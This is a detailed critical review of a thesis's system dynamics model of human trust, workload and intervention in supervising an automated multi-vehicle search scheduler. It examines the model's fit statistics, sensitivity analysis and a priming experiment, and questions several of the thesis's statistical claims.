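| | Low coverage | High coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Search tasks per two minutes | 2.38 | 4.42 |
| Replans per search task | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Seconds per replan | 7.7 | 4.5 |
| Total seconds per search task, with replanning | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Share of time spent on scheduling | 24% | 25% |

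The high group created nearly twice as many search tasks in almost the same time because these operators judged schedules faster and sent more new tasks with each replan. The software recorded the seconds per replan, but the number of replans per search task was estimated by fitting the model.

The straight line for the non-scheduling load is a rough approximation. In the first two minutes, operators spent on average 39% of their time on these duties, compared with 29% in the model. The load also rose again after ten minutes, when new orders allowed operators to destroy hostile targets. In individual missions, the load in the first two minutes ranged from 20% to 74%, so at least one operator was busy more than 70% of the time even without counting scheduling.

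The line is also an input, so nothing in the simulated search can change it. On the testbed, a faster search may find more targets, and the operator has to identify each one. A successful operator could therefore become busier, but the model has no link for this.

### Overload

High utilization reduces the value of the operator's interventions. The model multiplies the effect of search tasks by an overload factor $g$:

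$$h = V(S)\,g(w)$$

The human value added $h$ then returns to the coverage equation, which closes the loops. Clare specified $g$ as a list of points joined by straight lines:

| Utilization | 0% | 70% | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overload factor | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |

The 70% threshold comes from earlier studies of people supervising automated systems, where performance declined above that level. Clare took the general shape from Rudolph and Repenning's disaster model, which also separates the benefit of working harder from the harm of overload. Those sources don't determine the exact points between 70% and 100%. Some people can probably work well at 90%, and Clare later varied the threshold for that reason.

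The product of $V$ and $g$ is an inverted U, although neither factor is one by itself. At the start of the mission, when other duties take 30% of the operator's time, the operator adds 1.8 cells per second with 4 search tasks per two minutes, 1.9 with 5, 1.4 with 6 (when the operator is busy 80% of the time) and 0.4 with 7. Late in the mission, other duties take so little time that even an operator with no trust is busy less than 70% of the time.

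Simulated operators who create too few search tasks, making $V$ negative, slow the search. Oddly, they slow it less when they are overloaded, because the multiplication shrinks negative values of $V$ as well as positive ones. An operator who creates 1.9 search tasks per two minutes slows the search by about 0.7 cells per second at normal workload but by almost nothing at 90% utilization, so giving that operator more messages to answer would speed up the simulated search.

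### Following a disturbance around the loops

This example shows how a slower search affects two operators in the model. Both expect 2.5 cells per second, and the rate they perceive falls from about 2.4 to 2.0. Other duties take 20% of the first operator's time and 50% of the second's. The 20% figure is the model's usual value after about eight minutes, while the 50% figure and the slowdown are invented. The table gives the values before the slowdown and after trust has fully adjusted to the wider gap between the expected and perceived rates.

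| Step | Operator with 20% other duties | Operator with 50% other duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The performance gap widens | 5% → 20% | 5% → 20% |
| 2. Perceived capability falls | 72% → 30% | 72% → 30% |
| 3. Trust follows | 72% → 30% | 72% → 30% |
| 4. Search tasks per two minutes increase | 2.0 → 4.3 | 2.0 → 4.3 |
| 5. Replans per two minutes increase | 2.2 → 4.8 | 2.2 → 4.8 |
| 6. Utilization rises | 37% → 56% | 67% → 86% |
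| 7. Human value added changes (cells per second) | −0.6 → +1.9 | −0.6 → +0.7 |

Both operators speed up the search, but the busier one achieves much less with the same effort. If the search still seems too slow and trust falls to 15%, both create about 6 search tasks per two minutes. The first operator still adds about 2 cells per second. The second is now busy 100% of the time and adds nothing, so the search slows and trust falls further. The overload loop is reinforcing because four of its links reverse the direction of change: higher utilization lowers the overload factor, a slower search widens the gap, a wider gap lowers perceived capability, and lower trust increases interventions.

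The table shows the strength of each link, but the response in a full simulation would be far weaker, because expectations start drifting toward the slower rate immediately while trust takes minutes to fall. If the time constants are those fitted to all missions and the perceived rate stays at 2.0, the first operator's trust would drop only to about 63% before recovering, and the search-task rate would rise from 2.0 to 2.2.

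An ordinary slowdown therefore hardly affects a simulated operator whose trust is high. This helps explain why the fit to all missions needed the implausible starting expectation of 9.8 cells per second. The huge initial gap pulls trust down from 88% to roughly 40% in the first six minutes, which puts it on a steeper part of the search-task curve, where further changes in trust matter.

Clare demonstrated the overload loop with two simulated missions that differed only in the non-scheduling task load. One operator was busy about half the time, and the other was busy more than 75% of the time throughout. The overloaded operator noticed the poor performance and created more and more search tasks. After about 150 seconds, the harm from overload began to outweigh the benefit of the additional tasks, and the human value added declined. Clare calls this a vicious circle and puts its tipping point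 at roughly 80% utilization in this simulation.

The vicious circle lowered the overloaded operator's final coverage only somewhat. Performance in the CHAS model falls far less than in Rudolph and Repenning's model, where it collapses, because the vehicles keep searching at 2.9 cells per second even if the human value added is zero. The operator's expectations also fall toward the slower rate, which slows the loss of trust.

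The two runs confirm that the equations behave as Clare intended, but they don't show whether real operators work harder to less effect. Comments from operators in Clare's later experiment suggest that some reacted differently to high workload, relying more on the scheduler to relieve themselves of work. The simulated operator never does this, because workload has no direct effect on the search-task rate. Even when the tasks would take more than the available time, the model limits utilization to 100% and assumes that the operator completes all of them.

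### What the model leaves out

Simulated operators can act on their distrust only by creating search tasks. Real operators could also use what-if assignments or change the scheduler's priorities. The model cannot represent an operator who reacts to a poor schedule by spending longer on each replan without replanning more often, because the time per replan stays constant throughout a simulated mission.

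For the same reason, the model does not include learning to use the interface, although operators in the experiment became faster at replanning as the mission went on. Clare removed it from an earlier version, which worsened the fit to utilization, left the fit to coverage unchanged, and improved the fit to search tasks and replanning. Clare suggests restoring it for systems that take longer to learn.

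The model also excludes vehicle failures, lost vehicles, weather, communication delays, target movement and cooperation between several operators. Clare left these out to keep the model small enough to test. But vehicle failures and changes in the weather are among the usual reasons for having a person supervise the scheduler. The simulated operator only speeds up a search that is otherwise undisturbed, so the model may underestimate how much a person helps when something goes wrong.

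The model also leaves out boredom. Its overload factor is highest, at 1.05, when the operator has nothing to do, although people who watch a quiet system for a long time tend to become less attentive. Clare restricts the model to missions with a moderate or high workload, the only kind in the data.

At the other extreme, an operator in the model who is busy 100% of the time neither helps nor harms the search. Clare set the limit at zero because people under extreme stress tend to freeze and miss prompts, but left open whether it should be negative, since overloaded operators also make mistakes. The answer may depend on the automation, because some decentralized algorithms need time to settle after each change. An overloaded operator who kept interrupting one of them could leave the vehicles searching more slowly than if nobody had intervened.

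## How well the model fits the data

Clare first tested the CHAS model on sixty missions from Clare and colleagues' experiment with adjustable priorities, the same missions that had supplied most of the model's curves. The simulated area coverage matched the recorded coverage very closely and the simulated workload matched moderately well, but the simulated replan rate rose and fell at the wrong times. The coverage match is weaker evidence than it looks, because a curve that leaves out trust comes almost as close.

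### Six settings for each group

Clare compared the simulation with the average curves of three sets of missions: all sixty, the 26 with low coverage and the 11 with high coverage. Each set had about 50 recorded values, with 20 for coverage and 10 each for utilization, search tasks and replans.

An optimizer in Vensim then adjusted six settings for each set. It measured how far the four simulated curves lay from the recorded ones, changed the values to shrink the gap, and repeated this until small changes no longer helped. This kind of search finds a local minimum, so a very different combination of values might fit equally well or better. Clare took three more settings directly from the logs: the seconds per replan, and the starting level and slope of the non-scheduling task load. The automated search speed and the model's S-shaped curves stayed the same throughout.

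| Setting | All missions | Low coverage | High coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial trust | 88% | 91% | 26% |
| Trust time constant | 410 s | 445 s | 60 s |
| Initial expectation (cells per second) | 9.8 | 4.0 | 6.25 |
| Time constant for expectations | 190 s | 220 s | 220 s |
| Delay in perceiving performance | 150 s | 220 s | 210 s |
| Replans per search task | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Clare takes these values as support for the dynamic hypothesis. On this reading, operators in the high-coverage group expected more of the system, noticed changes sooner and adjusted their trust faster.

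Some of the interpretation rests on very small differences. The low-coverage group had the longest delay in perceiving performance, at more than three and a half minutes, but it was only ten seconds longer than the high-coverage group's. That difference is the basis for the claim that the low-coverage group divided its attention less well.

The column for all missions is also hard to reconcile with the other two. Its initial expectation of 9.8 cells per second is far above that of either group. If that figure were an average across missions, operators in the remaining 23 missions would have had to expect about 18 cells per second, nearly four times the fastest search the model allows. The model is nonlinear, so its settings need not average out exactly, but a discrepancy this large suggests the data do not determine the initial expectation well.

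The low initial trust of the high-coverage group agrees with its lower satisfaction ratings. This is partly because Clare used those ratings to shape the curve that converts trust into search tasks, and under that curve a group that creates many search tasks must have low trust. The initial trust value of 26% also depends on very little data. With a time constant of 60 seconds, 95% of the influence of initial trust disappears within three minutes, so only the first one or two of the ten intervals help much in estimating it.

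### Bias, variation and covariation

Besides R-squared and RMSE, Clare reports what kind of error the model makes, using a method that the economist Henri Theil published in 1966. It splits the mean square error (MSE), which is the square of the RMSE, into three parts:

$$\text{MSE} = (\bar{s} - \bar{d})^2 + (\sigma_s - \sigma_d)^2 + 2(1 - r)\,\sigma_s\sigma_d$$

Here $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{d}$ are the averages of the simulated and recorded curves, $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_d$ are their standard deviations, and $r$ is the correlation between the two curves.

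The first part of the error is **bias**. A simulated curve that always lies 5 points too low has only this kind of error. The second is **unequal variation**, which occurs when the simulated curve varies too little or too much. The third is **unequal covariation**, which occurs when the two curves do not move together, for example because the simulated operator replans most in the sixth minute and real operators replan most in the tenth.

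System dynamics modelers want the error to be small and to consist mostly of covariation, which they regard as unsystematic noise. This standard is reasonable for a model meant to reproduce levels and trends, but covariation is the error that matters most for predicting when people will replan.

Bias made up most of the error for coverage, from 63% to 80% depending on the group. The simulated curve was about 4 percentage points too low on average, although it ended close to the right value. Clare notes that the model underestimates coverage early in the mission and overestimates the rate at the end, and suggests refining the coverage equation. In the low-coverage and all-missions fits, the trust links probably contribute too, because the simulated operator starts with about 90% trust, and trust that high slows the search in this model.

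### Good levels, poor timing

The table gives the R-squared values for the original missions.

| Output | All missions | Low coverage | High coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area coverage | 0.977 | 0.988 | 0.981 |
| Utilization | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Search tasks | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Replans | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.04 |

The typical error for utilization was about 5 percentage points. The model reproduced the decline in workload over the mission, but this is a weak test of its feedback loops. Interventions became more frequent during the mission in both the simulation and the data, which by itself would have raised utilization. The decline therefore comes from the falling line for non-scheduling tasks, which Clare had derived from the same logs.

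The model's typical error in replan rate seems small, at 12% to 13%, but its R-squared is near zero because the model gets the average right and the timing wrong. In the fit to all missions, bias accounts for none of the replanning error and covariation accounts for 87%. The matching average is not a prediction, because the optimizer could adjust the number of replans per search task until the levels agreed.

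Assuming a constant replan rate equal to the group's average would have given more accurate predictions than the model did. The typical error of that assumption equals the standard deviation of the recorded rate. The R-squared and the three parts of the model's error together imply that this was at most 0.43 replans per two minutes for all missions, 0.34 for the low-coverage group and 0.51 for the high-coverage group. The model's typical errors were larger in all three cases, at 0.45, 0.39 and 0.61.

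The model fit the search-task data somewhat better. Across all missions, its typical error was 0.33 search tasks per two minutes, compared with about 0.38 for a flat line. For the low-coverage group, the flat line was again at least as good. For the high-coverage group, it is unclear from the published statistics which was better. The model therefore captured a little of the timing of search tasks, which depend directly on trust, but lost it in the step from search tasks to replanning.

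Clare argues that the model still reproduces the most important features of the data. It gives the high-coverage group a higher rate of intervention than the low-coverage group, shows interventions increasing during the mission, and follows some of the larger swings in search tasks. The curves do show these features, but the model did not predict the difference between the groups, because that difference comes from giving each group its own settings.

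Clare also defends a low R-squared for the low group in the robot data by arguing that the recorded curve was nearly flat. That defense would help here only if the replan rate had barely changed. But in Clare's comparison of the high- and low-coverage groups, both the replan rate (p = 0.005) and the search-task rate (p = 0.009) changed significantly over the mission, so the model probably missed at least some real change.

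Clare argues that no model can be truly validated, because every model simplifies, and that testing should build confidence in a model's usefulness. By that standard, whether the fit is good enough depends on what a designer needs. An estimate of how many schedules a typical operator will review in twenty minutes could be useful even though the model gets the timing wrong. But an interface that holds back messages when the operator is about to replan would need accurate timing.

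### How much a good coverage fit proves

The model appears to be most successful at fitting coverage. In all three sets, R-squared exceeded 0.97 and the simulated final coverage came within 2.7% of the recorded figure. Comparing the model's fit with and without trust would show how much this accuracy depends on trust.

The simplest curve without trust assumes that the vehicles and the operator together search at a constant speed. Clare had already fitted such speeds to the three sets of missions to estimate the value of search tasks. The next table compares the final coverage these speeds produce with the full model's final coverage, calculated from its reported errors.

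| | Low coverage | All missions | High coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed (cells per second) | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| Final coverage at constant speed | 50% | 65% | 76% |
| Final coverage in the CHAS model | 52.8% | 62.7% | 74.6% |
| Recorded final coverage | 53.2% | 61.7% | 76.6% |

The constant-speed curve, which leaves out trust, misses by about 3 percentage points in two cases and by less than 1 in the third, where it beats the full model. The full model does better overall, but it has six fitted parameters per group, while the constant-speed curve has one. Clare also chose the constant speeds to fit the whole curve. Speeds of 2.6, 3.3 and 5.0 would have matched the final coverage almost exactly.

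R-squared cannot separate the two explanations either, because it hardly distinguishes one saturating curve from another. When sampled once a minute, the curve for 2.4 cells per second matches the curve for 4.9 with an R-squared of 0.99, although the two end 26 percentage points apart. Even a straight line matches the curve for 4.9 with an R-squared of 0.97.

The test is also circular because the curve that converts search tasks into search speed came from the same three sets of missions. Once the optimizer gives each group roughly the right number of search tasks, the curve returns roughly the search speed Clare measured for that group, even if operators created search tasks for reasons unrelated to trust.

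Clare's own simplification of the model supports the same conclusion, because removing the modules for learning the interface, judging the scheduler by its unassigned tasks and deciding to intervene never changed the fit to coverage. Coverage data therefore cannot establish which account of the operator's decisions is correct.

### Sixty individual missions

Averages hide differences between people, so Clare also fitted the model to each of the sixty missions separately. The optimizer could now adjust nine settings per mission. The mean R-squared was 0.968 for coverage, 0.335 for utilization, 0.299 for search tasks and 0.160 for replanning.

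The fit to replanning looks better for individual operators than for the average of all missions, but the errors are larger. The typical error for an individual was 1.1 replans and 1.5 search tasks per two minutes, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 for the average. Operators created only 2.9 search tasks per two minutes on average, so the typical error in search tasks was about half that rate.

The high R-squared for coverage is weak evidence of a good fit. Clare also compared simulated and recorded final coverage across the sixty missions, and the simulated values accounted for only 54% of the variation in the recorded ones. The slope was 0.75, where a perfect model would have 1, so if one operator covered 10 percentage points more than another, the simulated difference was about 7.5 points on average. A constant speed chosen separately for each mission would have matched every final figure exactly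 with one adjustable number, although it would not have described the interventions.

The model's upper limit on human value added explains part of the shortfall, because it keeps a simulated mission from covering much more than 76% of the map. The high-coverage group averaged slightly more than 76%, so the model could not reproduce the best missions at any level of operator trust.

Across operators, fitted initial trust ranged from 0% to 100%, and both the trust time constant and the delay in perceiving performance ranged from 1 second to 1,200 seconds, the length of the mission. These round figures are probably the limits of the optimizer's search range. It seems unlikely that one operator noticed a change in performance within a second while another needed twenty minutes. More likely, the data contain too little information to determine the settings that reached these limits.

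### A busier experiment on the same testbed

A second test used data not used to build the model. The data came from an experiment that Clare and Cummings published in 2011, in which 31 other people each flew two ten-minute missions on OPS-USERS. The interface prompted them to replan every 30 seconds in one mission and every 45 seconds in the other, in varying order. There were 20 targets instead of 10, the vehicles moved five times faster, and operators received 71% more chat messages. Non-scheduling tasks alone took up about 45% of their time.

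The table gives the R-squared values for this experiment.

| Output | Prompts every 30 s | Prompts every 45 s |
|---|---|---|
| Area coverage | 0.938 | 0.955 |
| Utilization | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Search tasks | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Replans | 0 | 0 |

The zeros for replanning arise because Clare entered the replan rate for this experiment as a constant in each condition: 5.1 replans per two minutes with 30-second prompts and 4.5 with 45-second prompts. A constant rate cannot account for changes during the mission, so this experiment does not test whether the model can predict replanning.

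These rates also show that the prompts did not determine how often people replanned. Prompts every 30 seconds allow four prompted replans in two minutes, and prompts every 45 seconds allow two or three, so operators in both conditions must often have replanned without a prompt. Lengthening the interval by half reduced replanning by only about 12%. A designer choosing a prompt interval would want to know this effect in advance, but this version of the model needs the replan rate as an input.

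The model fit search-task creation better than any other kind of intervention on OPS-USERS. With both 30-second and 45-second prompts, operators created many search tasks at first, then fewer until about halfway through the mission. The rate then rose sharply only with 30-second prompts, and the model reproduced this difference. However, each curve has only five points, one for every two minutes of the ten-minute mission, and the model used five fitted parameters to describe the operator in each condition.

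Clare describes two changes to the model's parameter values, one for the heavier non-scheduling load and one for the faster automated search, but the published parameter lists show that seven settings of the S-shaped curves also differ. For example, the most search tasks an operator can create in two minutes rises from 8 to 12, the minimum falls from 1.9 to 0, and the level of trust at the middle of the search-task curve moves from 25% to 40%. Some of these changes are sensible for a faster mission. But if the curves have to be changed for a new experiment on the same testbed, a good fit afterwards does not show that the original curves would have predicted the new results.

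The fitted settings raise a further doubt. The same 31 people flew in both conditions, yet the time constant for their expectations is 235 seconds with 30-second prompts and 60 seconds with 45-second prompts. Busier people may well revise their expectations more slowly, but the model treats this time constant as a fixed characteristic of the operator and doesn't let workload affect it.

### Whether overload explains the equal coverage

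Operators prompted every 30 seconds were busy more than 70% of the time for almost the whole mission. Those prompted every 45 seconds exceeded that level only briefly, at the start. Coverage did not differ significantly between the conditions, and the model reproduced that result. Clare concludes that the model predicted this accurately because its overload loop canceled the benefit of the additional interventions.

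The parameter values do not support this conclusion. The automated search speed in this version is 30 cells per second, while human value added still lies between −1 and +2. At 29 cells per second for the whole mission, the vehicles cover 98.5% of the map in ten minutes, and at 32 they cover 99.0%. The operator, overloaded or not, can therefore change final coverage by only about half a percentage point, which guaranteed nearly equal coverage in the two conditions.

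The real operators also could not have raised coverage much by intervening more, even if none of them had been overloaded. The model's errors of 2.8% and 3.3% at the end of the mission imply that operators covered about 96% of the map in both conditions.

The simulated utilization curves fit the data worse than they did in the original experiment. With 30-second prompts, measured workload rose slightly during the first half of the mission and then fell, while simulated workload did the opposite. Clare attributes the mismatch to the model's use of a straight line to represent the load from non-scheduling tasks, which ignores fluctuations in that load. He suggests replacing the line with a curve or with the recorded load.

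Clare also compared the CHAS model with Nehme's 2009 model, which treats the operator as a server in a queue, like the queue model of the robot experiment. With prompts every 30 seconds, the CHAS model overestimated average utilization, and Nehme's model came closer. With prompts every 45 seconds, both models were within the margin of error. Nehme's model has no trust variable either, so matching average utilization is no better evidence for the trust loop than matching coverage.

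### Changing the settings by ten percent

To check whether small errors in the model's many estimated values would change its results drastically, Clare raised and lowered 21 settings by 10%, one at a time, starting from the fit to all missions. Final coverage never changed by more than 7%.

Coverage was most sensitive to the midpoint of the curve that gives the value of search tasks, followed by the automated search speed. The most influential settings that describe the operator were initial trust and the time constant for expectations, which changed coverage by only about 3%. Average utilization depended mainly on the non-scheduling task load at the start, the time per replan and the number of replans per search task. The five settings that affect only workload had almost no effect on coverage, because the simulated operator never became busy enough to trigger the overload loop.

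Clare concludes that the model is fairly robust, which holds for errors of 10%, but many settings are far more uncertain than that. The trust time constant was 60 seconds in one fit and 445 in another, and the initial expectation ranged from 4 to 9.8 cells per second. The model is most sensitive to a setting in a curve that Clare drew through three points. Clare also varied one value at a time, which misses combinations of errors that reinforce each other.

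Low sensitivity also makes it harder to infer trust from coverage. If a 10% change in initial trust changes coverage by only 3%, a small error in recorded coverage leads to a large error in the inferred trust. This is one reason such different settings can fit the same coverage data.

### Bands for human variability

Designers often need to know the range of likely outcomes as well as the average, for instance how many operators will be overloaded at some point. Clare estimated this range with a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with randomly drawn settings. For each of 1,000 simulated missions, Clare drew four settings from distributions fitted to the experimental data: the midpoint of the search-task value curve, the initial non-scheduling load, the time per replan and the number of replans per search task. The time per replan could be from half a second to 25 seconds.

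The innermost band around the average curve contains the middle 50% of simulated missions at each moment. The recorded averages for coverage, utilization, search tasks and replanning generally fell within this band, which Clare considers a decent measure of accuracy.

This test is easy to pass because the bands describe how much individual missions differ, while each recorded point is an average over sixty missions, which normally lies near the middle of the range. A stricter test would count how many of the sixty individual missions fell inside each band. If the bands were right, about half the missions would lie within the 50% band at any moment, and about 5% would lie outside the 95% band.

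Clare points out that the method keeps each drawn value for the entire mission and draws each setting independently, although an operator with low trust may well have low expectations too. A more important limitation for a model of trust is that the simulated operators all start with 88% trust and adjust it at the same speed. Clare varied only the settings that changed coverage or utilization by more than 4% in the sensitivity test, and the trust settings had smaller effects. The bands therefore leave out the differences in trust that, according to the dynamic hypothesis, separate good operators from poor ones.

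## The priming experiment: predictions made in advance

Clare next used the CHAS model to forecast how three changes to the training and the display would affect area coverage, then made those changes in a new experiment on OPS-USERS. None of them had the predicted effect across all operators. Later reports emphasize a 10% advantage in coverage for one group of video game players over another. That figure comes from an analysis of eleven people that was not among the experiment's hypotheses.

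### Quotations, a reference line and a delay

Forty-eight students and researchers at MIT (35 men and 13 women, average age 23) took part. After the same kind of training as in the experiment with adjustable priorities, each flew two twenty-minute missions. The orders changed every five minutes, as in the earlier dynamic missions, so covering ground was the top priority only at the start.

Clare varied three things. The first two were forms of priming, which here means giving operators information intended to shift their trust or expectations.

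After the tutorial, 16 people read six real comments by earlier operators who liked the system, such as "The automated scheduler was very fast." Another 16 read six complaints, including the one about having to trick the scheduler into doing things. The remaining 16 read nothing. Nearly all the complaints concerned the scheduler's decisions, but several of the favorable comments only called the system easy or fun to use, so the two passages were not exact opposites.

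The second change replaced the graph that compared schedule scores. In the new graph, a blue line showed the share of the map covered so far. The training materials described a red reference line as the average of previous users, but half the operators saw the average of the earlier low-coverage missions, which ended at 53.2%, and the other half saw the average of the high-coverage missions, which ended at 76.6%.

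Finally, the blue line appeared 120 seconds late in one of each operator's two missions. Half the operators had the delay in their first mission and half in their second.

A small window also opened on the map every two minutes for operators to rate perceived performance, expectations and trust.

### How the model produced its predictions

With the settings fitted to all sixty earlier missions, the model gives a final coverage of 62.7%. Clare started each prediction from these settings and changed one at a time.

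For the quotations, this was the operator's initial trust. Writers of the favorable comments had rated their satisfaction with the scheduler's plans 12% above average, and writers of the complaints had rated it 23% below. Clare assumed that reading the comments would change a new operator's initial trust by the same percentages, raising it from 88% to about 99% or lowering it to about 68%. This was a guess, because writers' satisfaction is weak evidence of how persuasive their comments are.

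Clare represented the reference line by changing the operator's initial expectation. The fitted value for the high-coverage group, 6.25 cells per second, was 56% above that for the low-coverage group. Clare therefore raised the general starting value of 9.8 by 56% for operators with the high line and left it unchanged for those with the low line. The simulated operator with the high line begins by expecting about 15 cells per second, three times the fastest search possible in the model.

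Clare set the time needed to perceive a change in performance to 130 seconds for the delayed graph and 10 seconds for the graph without a delay. The 10-second value was also an assumption, because the testbed could not measure what operators noticed.

The table compares the predictions with the average coverage at the end of the missions. Every mission counts in three rows, once for each factor.

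| Condition | Missions | Predicted coverage | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read complaints | 32 | 68.6% | 62.9% |
| Read nothing | 32 | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Read praise | 32 | 60.3% | 62.4% |
| Low reference line | 48 | 62.7% | 62.8% |
| High reference line | 48 | 67.5% | 63.2% |
| Graph without delay | 48 | 66.1% | 60.8% |
| Graph with 120-second delay | 48 | 63.1% | 65.1% |

The predictions missed by 2.9 percentage points on average. A prediction that every group would cover 61.7% of the map, the average in the earlier experiment, would have missed by only 1.5 points. The model's baseline transferred well to new people on the same system, but the changes it predicted from that baseline made it less accurate.

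Clare found no significant difference in coverage for the quotations (p = 0.984), the reference line (p = 0.961) or the delay (p = 0.486). The model predicted that complaints would add 5.9 points compared with reading nothing, but the measured difference was −0.8. Given the spread between missions reported in the thesis, the measured difference is uncertain by about 2 to 3 points, so a true gain of 5.9 is unlikely. The predicted effect of praise, a loss of 2.4 points, was too small for an experiment of this size to detect. The measured loss of 1.3 points fits that prediction about as well as it fits no effect.

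The experiment did support the general assumption that people can help the scheduler. In 80 of the 96 missions, coverage exceeded the 56.2% achieved in the earlier mission with an obedient operator. But coverage in individual missions ranged from 39.6% to 85.0%, and in at least four it exceeded the model's ceiling of about 76%.

### Praise raised trust, but complaints barely lowered it

Operators first rated their trust after the practice mission. The average was 6.19 out of 7 for those who had read praise, 5.44 for those who had read nothing and 5.13 for those who had read complaints. Praise raised trust significantly compared with reading nothing (p = 0.010), but complaints did not lower it significantly (p = 0.420). The same pattern held during the missions, when trust averaged 5.54, 4.82 and 4.46.

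Clare suggests that people will raise their trust in automation based on other users' reports, but need to experience its failings themselves before they lower it. The complaints may also have been too mildly worded, or the practice mission may have already corrected their effect.

The complaints lowered trust by about 6%, much less than the 23% assumed in the model, which partly explains the model's prediction error. The praise raised trust by 14%, close to the assumed 12%. The comparison between praise and no quotations is therefore the fairest test of the model in the experiment, but it also has the smallest predicted effect.

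At the end of the experiment, operators filled in a twelve-question trust survey, scored from −28 to 44. The three groups no longer differed significantly (p = 0.371), and Clare concludes that the effects of priming do not last. But the averages were still in the same order: 9.3 for the group given complaints, 14.1 for the group given neither complaints nor praise, and 15.3 for the group given praise. With only 16 people per group and widely scattered scores, the survey could easily have missed a lasting difference. The earlier rating also used a single question instead of this survey, so comparing the two results does not directly show that trust converged.

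The five participants with military experience averaged 0.8 on the final survey, compared with 14.3 for everyone else. Five people are too few for a firm conclusion, but they resemble the model's intended users more closely than the students do.

### Strikes on the wrong targets

The quotation groups did differ in how often they destroyed targets they should not have, a measure that the CHAS model leaves out. In 14 missions, an operator destroyed a friendly target, or a hostile one when the orders forbade it. Eleven of these missions came from people who had read complaints (p = 0.002).

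This p-value is again based on missions instead of people. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, warns that such analyses can produce meaningless results. The finding holds only narrowly when people are counted. Eleven missions must involve at least six people. In the least favorable case, six of the 16 people who read complaints made a mistake and three of the other 32 did, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. Clare compared the quotation groups on 24 measures, so one result at that level could easily be chance.

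Clare prefers the explanation that operators who read complaints had less spare attention and missed or misunderstood an order. Compared with operators who had read praise, they took 61% longer to answer a chat question in the fifth minute and 46% longer in the eleventh. Clare also considers that distrustful operators might have broken the rules out of frustration, or that people who expected poor results might have brought them about.

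Two results weaken the attention explanation. In the eleventh minute, the people who had read nothing were just as slow to answer as those who had read complaints, at about 27 seconds, but they made few mistaken strikes. The groups also did not differ significantly in utilization (p = 0.242). The cause therefore remains unclear. If the effect is real, it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to improve coverage by lowering trust, because wrongly destroying a target matters far more than searching a few percent more of the map.

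### An expectation that moved the wrong way

Clare intended the high reference line to raise operators' expectations, but expected performance averaged 5.36 with the high line and 5.73 with the low one (p = 0.032). Perceived performance was also lower with the high line, at 4.88 compared with 5.31 (p = 0.034), although both groups covered almost exactly the same share of the map.

In the CHAS model, perceived performance is a delayed copy of the actual coverage rate. These ratings suggest that people also judge a rate against a standard, so the same search seems worse when the line is high. The ratings differed mainly in the second half of the mission, perhaps because operators with the high line could see by then that they were falling behind.

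Two other features of the experiment complicate this reading. The low-line group happened to include more frequent gamers (p = 0.018), and gamers gave higher ratings for both perceived and expected performance, so gaming experience rather than the line may explain some of the difference. The survey question about expectations was also ambiguous. The model uses the pace that an operator thinks the system *should* achieve, but an operator asked how well they "expect" it to be performing may give a forecast. An operator who has just watched the blue line fall short could reasonably forecast worse performance without lowering their standards.

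The written comments show why a larger shortfall does not always lead to more intervention. Of the operators with the high line, 79% wrote about pressure or frustration, compared with 13% of those with the low line. One wanted to "constantly change my plans" until the blue line rose, which is how the simulated operator reacts. Others felt that coverage was out of their control, and one gave up on the graph. The high-line group's confidence in their own performance was 30% lower (p < 0.001). The model has no variable for confidence and no point at which an operator stops trying.

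Some people given the low line relaxed once they were ahead, and one said they had probably "slacked off". Another switched from covering ground to tracking targets. These reactions are consistent with the model, in which low expectations reduce effort, but the two groups did not differ measurably in how often they intervened.

After the experiment, Clare ran the model again with the initial expectation raised by 13% instead of 56%. The new predictions came within one standard error (a measure of the uncertainty in an average) of the results. The 13% came from the relative difference between the groups' average performance gaps, 7.6% and 6.7%, which was far from significant (p = 0.753). Measured expectations had fallen, so a revision based on them would have lowered the initial expectation. The new predictions matched better mostly because a smaller change to the model produces a smaller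 predicted effect, and the experiment found no effect.

### The delayed graph

The model predicted that the delay would reduce coverage by 3 points. Operators instead covered 4.3 points more with the delay than without it. Clare reports this difference as not significant (p = 0.486), but that figure is probably wrong.

Each person flew one mission with the delay and one without, which makes this comparison more sensitive than the others. If each person's results on the two missions were uncorrelated, the published averages and standard deviations would give a p-value of about 0.015, and a positive correlation would make it lower. The discrepancy is even clearer for the time spent tracking targets, which fell from 90.0% without the delay to 85.8% with it, with a reported p-value of 0.968. Given those averages and standard deviations, an ordinary paired test could not produce a p-value above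 about 0.03, whatever the individual results were.

The likely cause is an adjustment for operators' scores on a questionnaire about how well they understand and control their own learning. *A cautionary note on the use of the Analysis of Covariance (ANCOVA)* explains that when each participant experiences several conditions, the researcher has to center such scores by hand, because common statistics programs do not do so. Centering means subtracting the average score from each score. Without it, the program tests the effect of the delay on a hypothetical operator with a score of zero, although the actual scores ran from 141 to 229.

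The delay therefore seems to have shifted the system's effort from tracking to searching, whereas the model had predicted the opposite for coverage. Clare found no significant difference in how often people replanned or created search tasks, so the reason for the shift is unknown. Operators with the delayed graph were also worse at updating the identity of unknown targets from chat messages (52.6% correct, compared with 71.4%; p = 0.002).

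The experiment is still a poor test of the model's perception delay. Operators could judge their progress from the shading on the map, which was never delayed, so delaying the graph may not have delayed their perception of changes by two minutes. The experiment shows that the model was wrong about the effect of this display, but it doesn't show that a real delay in perception would be harmless.

### The gamer result

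Clare found no overall effect of the quotations on coverage, then looked at people who played computer or video games at least once a week. None of the five hypotheses was about gamers, though there was some reason to look at them, since they used the interface faster and were unevenly distributed between the reference lines.

Eighteen people met the definition. The table gives average coverage for those who had read complaints or praise. The figures for non-gamers follow from the published group averages.

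| | Read complaints | Read praise |
|---|---|---|
| Gamers | 66.0% (5 people) | 59.6% (6 people) |
| Non-gamers | about 61.5% (11 people) | about 64.1% (10 people) |

The 10% improvement is the difference of 6.4 percentage points in the first row, which was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.086). A footnote in the thesis gives a significant result (p = 0.046) for gamers who saw the low reference line, but that comparison had only four people in each group.

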